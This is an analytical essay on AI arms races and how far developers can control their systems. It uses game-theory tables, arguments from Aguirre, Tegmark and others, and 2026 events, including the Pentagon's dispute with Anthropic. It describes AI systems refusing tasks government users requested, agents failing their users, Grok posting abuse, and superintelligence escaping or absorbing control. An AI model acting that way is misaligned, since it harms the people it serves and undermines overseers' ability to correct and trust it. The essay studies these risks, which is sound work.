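# Arms races over AI that can be controlled fully, partly or not at all

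## What do control of an AI system and an arms race mean?

An AI arms race is a competition in which rival states or companies hurry to build more capable AI than each other because each fears coming second. The idea has had official standing in the United States since July 2025, when the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect similar language about China from both parties in Congress and from industry lobbyists.

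The builder of an AI system may not be able to control it, and how much control a builder expects should affect how hard it is worth racing to build one. One conjecture is that nobody would race to build a system that nobody can control, because it would have no military or commercial value. Under this conjecture, a system that its owner can control fully would be worth racing for and would not cause accidents. A race would be both likely and dangerous if control were partial, because the system would obey often enough to be worth having but still disobey often enough to cause serious harm.

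"Control", "race" and "dangerous" each have more than one meaning. The conjecture seems plausible, but it can be true under some meanings and false under others.

### Control and its partial forms

Control, or steerability, here means how reliably an AI system does what its operator intends, including stopping on command. The simplest measure is a probability, where 0 means the system never follows its operator (no control), 1 means it always does (full control), and anything in between means partial control. A single number is crude, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, for instance, breaks human control into several criteria, but one number is enough for simple models of a race.

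The middle of the scale is where the trouble lies, since "partial control" can describe at least four quite different situations.

One kind of failure is random, meaning that the system errs with about the same small probability every time, whatever the stakes. At 1 percent per task, the chance of at least one failure in a hundred tasks is about 63 percent, so the owner soon learns the rate and can plan for it with spares, double checks and insurance. Armed forces are used to accidents. Paul Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in service, and that the military treats this as business as usual. A known rate of random failure is therefore unlikely to deter a military from using a weapon it wants.

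Rare-case failure is harder to cope with. The system works reliably in daily use but fails in unusual, high-stakes conditions, so a long record of success is little evidence that it will work when those conditions arise. Scharre gives an example from ordinary machinery, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the Osprey program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic phenomenon called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. An AI system could likewise follow orders throughout peacetime but fail in the first hour of a war, under conditions that testers had been unable to reproduce.

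Fading control weakens as capability grows. Scharre describes a version caused by speed, in which each side automates more of its forces to keep up with the other's machines, until those forces act faster than political leaders can decide. Every weapon may still work as designed, yet nobody can reliably limit or end the fighting. Something similar has already happened in finance, where high-speed trading programs contributed to "flash crashes". Regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but states at war have no regulator to impose them. Fading control also makes it harder to learn from experience, because good behavior in today's system is weak evidence about how its successor will behave. It also means that the rival who is ahead in the race has the least control.

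Finally, the owners may overestimate their control. Engineers do not know the accident rate of a technology still in development, and Scharre adds that pressure can distort an organization's perception of risk. Sociologists have offered this explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Overestimation can accompany any of the other failures. It probably matters most for the conjecture, because owners decide whether to race based on the control they think they have, while what happens afterwards depends on the control they actually have. A system that nobody can control could still start a race if enough people in charge believed they could control it.

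Control of an AI system does not imply safety for anyone other than its operator. A missile under full control flies exactly where its owner sends it and kills the people there. Full control removes accidents but not deliberate harm. Some of the fear behind the race is that a rival's AI will work properly. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also describe how a state might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons, if it sees its rival about to acquire a weapon capable of neutralizing its defenses. This could happen without any malfunction. The term "shared disaster" is best kept for a loss of control that harms every rival, whoever caused it. A war between states with fully controlled AI systems is a different kind of harm, and more control does not obviously make it less likely.

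### Three games

Much of the argument about racing uses game theory. A model lists the choices open to each side, here to race or to show restraint, and gives each side a payoff for every outcome, which is a number for how much that side likes it. A side's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other side does. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but it may not be good for anyone.

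*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, takes its first examples from nuclear weapons. Suppose building a bomb costs 1, and a state with the bomb can take 2 from a rival without it. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state choosing the row.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Build | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

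A state that builds earns 1 instead of 0 if its rival does not build, and −1 instead of −2 if its rival does. Building is the best reply either way, so both states build and earn −1, although each would prefer the 0 it would earn if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to build. A promise to hold back would do little, since each side gains by breaking it.

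Whether to fire the weapons is a different decision. In the essay's version, each side can retaliate after an attack, but striking first somewhat weakens the other side's retaliation.

| | Rival holds fire | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| Strike | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

Each side does better by matching its rival: it gets 0 rather than −2 by holding fire if the rival holds fire, and −4 rather than −5 by striking if the rival strikes. So there are two equilibria, one where both hold fire and one where both strike, and both sides prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and some writers on AI call it a trust dilemma. Neither side wants to cheat on a cooperative partner, but neither is sure that the other will cooperate.

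In a harmony game restraint is the best reply whatever the other side does. AI that is wholly beyond control would be a natural case. Say that building it costs 1 and leads with certainty to a disaster that costs every rival 10:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| Race | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

A state has no reason to build an AI system that cannot be controlled, even if it is sure its rival will, because building one would only add the cost of development to a disaster that will happen anyway. No treaty is necessary as long as every state understands these payoffs. If one state misjudges them and builds the system, the other suffers the disaster too, even if it builds nothing.

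According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the choice among these games depends on the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when that chance is low, a stag hunt when it is higher, and harmony when loss of control is certain. Abraham, Kavner and Moon start with a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive a trust dilemma from the assumptions that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would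 give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. *The Selfish Moratorium* models the same choice and reports that racing is not always the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is best whatever the rival does.

These writers largely agree on the logic and disagree mainly about payoffs. The numbers chosen for the prize, the disaster and the chance of losing control determine which game follows, so a numerical model is more useful here than an analogy.

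### Arms races and technology races

Scholars of war mostly use the term "arms race" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can mean any hurried rivalry. Scharre relies on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more nations must increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic case.

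A technology race is a competition to develop a general-purpose technology and adopt it across a whole economy. Losing one can matter as much as losing an arms race. Scharre notes that between 1830 and 1890, the early industrializers Britain and Germany more than doubled their output per person while Russia's rose by 7 percent, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land.

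He objects to the phrase "AI arms race" because AI is not a weapon but a technology more like electricity or the combustion engine, and because military spending on it was far too small to count as an arms race. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. He prefers to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and provoke them to respond. Meserole (2018) had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that AI makes this dilemma worse, because no government knows how its rivals will use the technology or how powerful it will become.

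The objection's figure of 0.7 percent is out of date as a guide to American ambitions in 2026. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Pentagon requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", about 7 percent of a total of $1,450 billion. That includes $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them. The lines for AI alone, chiefly $46 billion for computing infrastructure, come to around 3.4 percent of the total. The comparison with 2020 is loose, since the older figure covered only research and development. One small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, started in late 2025 with about $225 million, and Trimble, in *Debrief*, reports a plan to give it $54.6 billion.

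Congress may not grant these requests, though. The whole $102.5 billion depends on a special budget bill, and Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, described that bill's passage in October as doubtful. In the ordinary defense bill, senators put $6.2 billion out of nearly $1.1 trillion into drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Defense, 2027*.

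Wallace's test concerns total military spending, and the latest full-year figures do not meet it. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that American spending fell by 7.5 percent in real terms in 2025, mainly because military aid to other countries dropped sharply. Chinese spending rose by 7.4 percent, its largest increase in a decade, but stayed at 1.7 percent of the country's economy. From 2016 to 2025, Chinese spending grew by an average of about 5.5 percent a year and American spending by little more than 1 percent. If Congress approved everything in the 2027 request, American defense funding would rise by about 44 percent in one year. That would be an abnormal increase, but Wallace's definition also requires one in a second country.

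State involvement has changed more clearly than spending. In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives ordering faster adoption of AI, one for the whole government and one for the national security agencies. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, complains that no dedicated money for the software followed (his employer sells such software). The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports on the timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. So the term "arms race" in its strict sense still does not fit, at least on the 2025 figures, but military AI is no longer a negligible part of the budget.

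Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race". They argue that AI competition has no finish line, because knowledge leaks and a leader's success shows everyone else what to aim for. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, and that AI able to improve itself might be an exception, though they doubt it. If they are right, the winner's advantage is small even with perfect control, and the conjecture loses some of its force for AI that can be controlled fully as well as for AI that can't be controlled at all.

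For the conjecture, it is enough to use a looser sense of "arms race" in which each rival speeds up because the other does. This can happen between companies, or between armies whose budgets are growing at a normal rate of 4 percent.

### Intensity and danger

The intensity of racing is how strongly rivals prefer speed to restraint, and its danger is the probability that the race ends in a shared disaster. Either can be high while the other is low, though they are easy to confuse. Scharre denies that there is an arms race but still thinks the competition is dangerous, because the perception of a race could lead militaries to field AI before they have finished testing it. His example of the F-35 fighter shows that a project can be slow overall and still get ahead of its testing. The aircraft took 25 years to get from first conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before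 its first test flight.

The intensity of an arms race shows in budgets, deadlines and the rules that officials are willing to drop. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a panel of officials in October 2026, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away". Arbel and Tokson also quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means agreement between what an AI system does and what people want from it. This plain preference for speed under partial control is evidence of intensity, but it does not show how likely the disaster is, which depends on how the systems behave in conditions that may not have arisen yet.

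More control makes each attempt safer, but it may also make attempts more attractive. Suppose that with poor control only one developer tries, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Better control cuts the chance to 10 percent per attempt, and now ten developers try. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 percent. If only three developers tried, it would be about 27 percent. Whether better control raises or lowers the overall risk therefore depends on how strongly rivals respond.

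Danger is roughly the chance that somebody races multiplied by the chance that control then fails. The conjecture assumes that nobody races to build AI that can't be controlled, and full control can't fail, so danger exists only when control is partial. The weak point is the assumption about no control, because whether somebody races depends on how much control rivals think they have. If they believe in control that they don't have, somebody races and failure is certain, so danger is greatest where the conjecture puts it at zero.

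## Is an AI system that nobody can steer worth anything?

The assumption that nobody would race to build uncontrollable AI comes from a short argument about value:

1. A weapon or product is valuable to its owner because it serves the owner's purposes.
2. A system that nobody can steer does not serve its owner's purposes.
3. The companies and states that might build or buy such a system know this.

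Conclusion: companies and states will not compete for a system that nobody can steer.

Several writers on AI have made similar arguments since 2023, usually without setting out every step. They mostly agree that a lack of control destroys an AI system's value, but disagree about whether the people in charge realize this.

### Versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, addressed his version of this argument in 2023 to people who wanted to beat China to AGI. He argued that alignment might be the "binding constraint" on deploying AGI, the one obstacle holding it back. He thought society would not let a company release a system with, say, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, and he expected a public reaction as intense as the covid lockdowns and probably as clumsy. Even without a risk of extinction, a company could hardly sell a model across the whole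 economy if it could not stop the model from breaking the law. He concluded that anyone who wanted to win the race should spend far more on alignment.

Aschenbrenner's claim about deployment leaves a gap, because a company can use a new model internally without convincing the public of anything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI labs face little regulation, are very good at using AI and already put their latest models to work. A lab could therefore use a model to help build the next one even if the model were too hard to control to sell.

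Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the argument to ordinary business in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and they expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." In one of their examples, a robot is told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that took orders so literally would never be trusted with an important decision. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which they think needs a deeper analysis, so their essay supports the argument for products but not for weapons.

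Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *The Hopium Wars* (2024) against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would hurry to build powerful AI and use its lead to contain its adversaries. He thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", which both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, unlike an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He recommends building "tool AI" instead, meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals. According to Tegmark, today's military AI is already tool AI, because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology.

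Anthony Aguirre goes furthest. In *Control Inversion* (2025) he says that people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can do five things:

- understand what it is doing (comprehensibility)
- change its goals
- set limits on its behavior
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

Aguirre argues that people could not do these things with a superintelligent system. He compares them to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the speed of her company. Each of her working days is ten working weeks for her staff, so by the time she has read a report and answered it, her answer is out of date. She may still hold the title, but she does not run the company in any useful sense, even if her staff are loyal. Aguirre concludes that superintelligence would "absorb" power rather than grant it as a tool does. Being first to build it would only determine who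 released it, and the builder would not possess it for long.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in a way that changed the balance of power, because everyone else caught up. Being first would matter enormously only if AI improved itself so fast that a lead of six months became a lead of centuries. But if an AI system rewrote itself many times in one night, its builders would have no chance to fix its faults along the way, and Alexander thinks it would almost certainly stop doing what they wanted. On this view, winning the race would matter most in the case where the winner was least likely to control the AI. Alexander was skeptical that AI would improve itself this fast, at least with the methods of the time.

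Tegmark and Aguirre both believe that AGI beyond anyone's control would be worthless, or much worse than worthless, to whoever built it. They wrote their essays because they also believe that companies and governments are racing to build it anyway. If they are right about both, uncontrollable AI has no value, and people race for it because they do not understand what they would get. Their work therefore supports the claim that AI has no value if nobody can control it, but counts against the claim that nobody would race to build such AI.

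The argument about value applies only if nobody can control AGI, and whether that will be the case is a separate dispute. One reader of *The Hopium Wars* objected that only one method of control has to work, however many others fail. Tegmark answered that the reader's own plan for alignment contained no proofs and no numerical limits on risk, which regulators require even for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

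### Threats that nobody can call off

Some threats work because the person making them has given up control, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A government that threatens to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute is hard to believe, since it would be destroying itself. But it can move troops or put its forces on alert, and each step slightly raises the chance of a war that nobody has chosen. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The other side has to take it seriously because nobody fully controls the outcome.

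Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine is a computer connected to enough bombs to destroy all human life, and it sets them off automatically if an enemy crosses a stated line. Nobody can switch it off, so the enemy cannot hope that its owner will back down. Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, cheap and controllable, among other qualities, and he opposed building the machine because it was not controllable enough. A single failure would kill too many people and leave no chance to intervene.

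The Soviet Union built a milder version called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership first had to activate the system in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communication with the leadership failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union kept the crew. Perimeter was also meant to reduce the pressure on leaders to launch on an uncertain warning, since they would know that retaliation would follow even if they were dead.

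These cases show that a weapon can be useful even if its owner can't stop it. But the owner gives up only the power to stop it and still needs the rest of the machine to be extremely reliable, so the cases don't show that a weapon can be useful with no control at all. A doomsday machine deters an enemy only if it goes off when the enemy does what it was warned not to do, and not otherwise. If it might go off at any time, the enemy gains nothing by holding back. An AI system that never did what its operator intended would therefore be useless as a deterrent once it was running.

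An AI system that nobody can steer might have some value before it is switched on. A state that feared invasion could build one, leave it off, and threaten to switch it on if foreign troops crossed the border. Control of the switch alone would give the system some value as a deterrent, so "no control, no value" is false if taken literally. But this probably wouldn't start much of a race. A weak state might badly want such a deterrent, but it would have no particular reason to get one before its rival did, because the deterrent works about as well if it arrives second. A more capable version would also add little once the first one could already destroy everybody.

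### Other gains from a system that does not obey

A company might build a system it cannot control in order to learn how to build one it can control. Its researchers could study why the system disobeys, use its output to train a successor, or show investors what the next version might do. The system's value then comes from its expected successor. This is probably the most realistic way for rivals to end up racing through a stage of very poor control, because each could dismiss its current system's failures as temporary.

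However, researchers can safely study a disobedient system only if they can contain it and turn it off. Those are two of the five abilities on Aguirre's list, so a system studied this way is partly controlled even if nobody can direct it to do useful work. If it could escape, its research value would have to be weighed against whatever it did outside the laboratory.

A few people would be satisfied with AI that nobody controls. Tegmark describes a small "replacement" school, whose members regard smarter machines as the next stage of evolution and do not mind if humanity loses its place. He names the AI researcher Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement in favor of accelerating technology, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "gloriously, inherently uncontrollable". An unsteerable system might be well suited to someone who wants to create a successor to humanity.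 Tegmark predicts that this school would lose a global referendum. Companies can train models without public approval, but people with this aim would still need customers and investors, most of whom want something else.

A system could also ignore its owner and still do good. Governments set up independent central banks partly because they expect better decisions from a bank they cannot give orders to. Aguirre himself, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), allows that humanity may one day choose to build AI systems that are less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". If such a system helped everyone equally, the country that built it would have little advantage over one that did not. Both might be impatient to have it, but neither would need to fear the other building it first.

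### Do builders and buyers know how much control they have?

The argument assumes that companies and states can recognize an uncontrollable system and will decline to build it. This seems to me the weakest part of the case only if one ignores how openly the

 leaders of AI companies discuss the danger. As Aguirre notes, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a statement that advanced AI poses a risk of extinction. Yet their companies went on building it. They may have expected to solve the problem of control in time, or they may have had reasons to continue even if they did not.

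Overconfidence would explain much of the race to build AI that nobody can steer. Aguirre says that when military and intelligence leaders discuss AGI in private, they ask how to get it first, on the unstated assumption that whoever builds it will control it. He offers no documents for this, but he does cite a public recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, with what Aguirre calls surprisingly little justification.

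Buyers also make mistakes about much simpler software. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of the cases it "predicted" in testing were ones doctors had already recognized. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex AI, but it also shows hospitals using a product that did not do what they thought it did.

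Even a well-informed company may go ahead with an AI system that nobody can steer if other people bear most of the harm when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor mention fires in garment factories and accidents in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation. Companies in these industries competed by neglecting safety, since workers and passengers could not easily judge the risk and bore most of the harm. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear the costs. No regulator can make a company pay for a disaster whose damage exceeds everything the company owns, because the company would go bankrupt.

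Timing makes the problem worse. Suppose that a company earns $1 billion a year from an AI system, and that each year there is a 10 percent chance that the system slips out of control for good. The failure takes ten years on average, so the company expects to earn $10 billion before it happens. The failure then destroys $5 billion of the company's own assets and does $100 billion of damage to everyone else. The company comes out $5 billion ahead on average, although the failure is certain to happen eventually. The average result for everyone combined, including the company, is a loss of $95 billion. More generally, the company gains on average as long as its yearly profit is larger than the yearly chance of failure multiplied by its own loss from a failure, however much the failure harms others. An executive who expects to leave in three years has even less reason to wait for better control.

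The AI Futures Project adds that careful buyers do not determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may wait for decades while less cautious users adopt it at once. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok, which is built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update and spent hours posting abuse. Its owner took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. That same summer, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, including Grok's developer, xAI. Grok was still under partial control, since its owner could switch it off, but the episode did not destroy demand for it.

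Narayanan and Kapoor reply that states have no obvious reason to race to adopt unsafe AI, because a country that adopts it suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare this to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never led to an arms race and provoked a strong public backlash in many countries. The comparison is reasonable for hospital software and delivery robots, but it does not apply to a loss of control that harms every country, because each country would then suffer only part of the harm caused by its own recklessness.

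### What control is worth to customers

The clearest early evidence that control adds commercial value comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it often treated an instruction as text to continue. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. The researchers trained it to follow instructions in three steps. First, people wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. People then ranked the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

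Human judges preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the judges preferred the tuned one about 85 percent of the time. Tuning the large model took about 60 units of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for the original training. Because better control takes so little extra computing, a company has a strong reason to add it, whether or not it cares about safety. But customers had been paying OpenAI for access to the untuned GPT-3 since 2020, so the poorly controlled model was still worth something, though less than the tuned one.

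Control matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks. Aguirre points out that each step of a 20-step task must be about 97 percent reliable for the whole task to succeed even half the time. Yet customers of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, often get little control over them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) reviews incidents in which agents failed their users, and finds that the interfaces let people hand over authority but gave them almost no way to limit it. Users who regained control generally did so from outside, with a second device or an administrator's help, and in one case the police had to enter an apartment. When vendors did impose limits, they were usually blunt. Figma, a design company, disabled its Make Design feature, and Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot.

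Self-driving cars are a harsher example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the safer ones did better commercially. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and became the leader in safety. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024.

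Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the more successful companies did better because they were safer. The evidence is suggestive, but four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which was also aggressive, remained in business. California also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash, so the company lost its permits partly for what its staff did afterwards. Transport is also a favorable case because everyone can see which car hit whom. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do. Competition from TikTok led other platforms to rely more on such algorithms, and the market did little to punish them.

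GPT-3, Bing and Grok show that control adds value, or at least that customers will put up with poor control when mistakes do little damage. Cruise comes closest to showing that a lack of control can remove all value, but its cars did what their operators intended nearly all the time. So a product can lose its whole market long before control falls to zero if its failures do a lot of damage and are easy to trace. None of the companies behind these products tried to sell a system that never obeyed, so the commercial evidence about that extreme is indirect.

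### What armed forces want from AI

Armed forces have put their demand for control in writing. The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012. Its January 2023 version required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon had to keep to the time and area that its commander intended, and otherwise break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. Developers had to test it under realistic conditions. Senior officials had to review many such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive that review for urgent military need. The Pentagon thus valued control highly but was prepared to accept less assurance of it when it needed a weapon urgently. Other armies have given up gas and germ weapons partly because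 they could not control where these spread.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should steer Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The military had used Claude in connection with various operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the dispute unfolded. In January Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

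Anthropic and the Pentagon feared different failures. Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It feared that a system would do something nobody intended. The Pentagon feared that Claude would do what Anthropic intended when a commander wanted something else. This had already happened on a small scale. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

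A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one, on September 25. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems that never change. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. By this reasoning, a fully controllable model can still be a risk to its user, because the maker holds part of the control.

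Politics may have driven part of the dispute, which makes it an imperfect measure of what control is worth. In August, Rita Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes her finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" and had wanted to make an example of the company. Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

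Still, the military had used Claude for well over a year under restrictions it did not choose, so a model it could only partly steer was clearly worth having. It gave Claude up when it could hope for more control from another company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic, the Associated Press reports. The government's lawyers also told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If so, one of the world's largest buyers of military technology is buying AI models even though it cannot easily tell how much control it is getting.

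## Why would partial control start a race that no control would not?

A poorly controlled AI system can be worth having, but it may not be worth racing for. A state has to weigh the prize against the chance of a disaster and guess what its rival will do. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, compared three versions of this choice. In all of them, building AI costs 1 and each side has 10 to lose.

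An ordinary arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a side that builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In what Grace calls a suicide race, everyone loses everything as soon as anyone builds, so neither side should build, as in the harmony game. Grace then supposes that building brings disaster half the time. A side that builds alone now loses 1 on average, so it does better to hold back if its rival holds back. But if its rival builds, it loses 6 on average by joining in and 10 by holding back, so this version is a stag hunt.

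These games differ only in the chance of disaster, so a single model can cover all three.

### A model with two states

This model is an illustration, not a published result, but it is close to the one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two states each choose to race or refrain. If neither races, nothing happens. If only one races, it builds advanced AI first. If both race, each has an even chance of being first. The winner's system obeys with probability q. If it obeys, the winner gains V and the other state loses L. If it doesn't, both states lose D.

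This table gives the expected payoff to the state choosing the row:

| | Rival refrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −qL − (1−q)D |
| Race | qV − (1−q)D | q(V−L)/2 − (1−q)D |

A state that races alone gets the prize V with probability q and the disaster with probability 1−q. A state that refrains while its rival races faces the same chance of disaster, but it loses L if the rival's system obeys. If both race, each wins half the time, so its average payoff is (V−L)/2 when the winner's system obeys.

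If the rival refrains, a state gains from racing only when qV > (1−q)D, or equivalently when q > D/(V+D). The worse the disaster, the more control a state needs before it will start a race.

If the rival races, the term (1−q)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so racing is better than refraining by q(V+L)/2, which is positive for any q above 0. Refraining does nothing to prevent the disaster, because the rival will build the system anyway, and it gives up an even chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the point at which rivals deploy AGI does not depend on how bad the disaster would be.

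Fear of disaster can therefore stop a state from starting a race, but in this model it can't stop a state from joining one.

### From no control to full control

Suppose that winning is as good as losing is bad, and that a disaster is nine times as bad as losing (V = L = 1 and D = 9). Racing alone is then worth 10q − 9, refraining against a racer is worth 8q − 9, and racing against a racer is worth 9q − 9.

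With no control and any cost of building, however small, this is the harmony game, and nobody races, as the conjecture predicts.

Between 0 and 90 percent control, the game is a stag hunt. Above 90 percent it is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race.

The conjecture is weaker just above zero control. At 1 percent control, joining a rival's race is still worth 0.01 more than staying out, so two suspicious states could race for a system that will almost certainly destroy them. This result depends on the cost of building. With Grace's numbers, where building costs a tenth of what each side has at stake, neither side would build below 10 percent control, each would copy the other between 10 and 55 percent, and both would build regardless above that. So "no control, no race" holds over a reasonable range of control levels only if building is expensive compared with what is at stake.

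The essay used this kind of reasoning to answer Hunter Ash, who had argued that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not carry over to AGI. Ash wrote that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so he thought restraint made no sense unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The essay replies that the chance needed to justify restraint depends on how bad doom is compared with the prize. It is 50 percent only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. The essay adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more.

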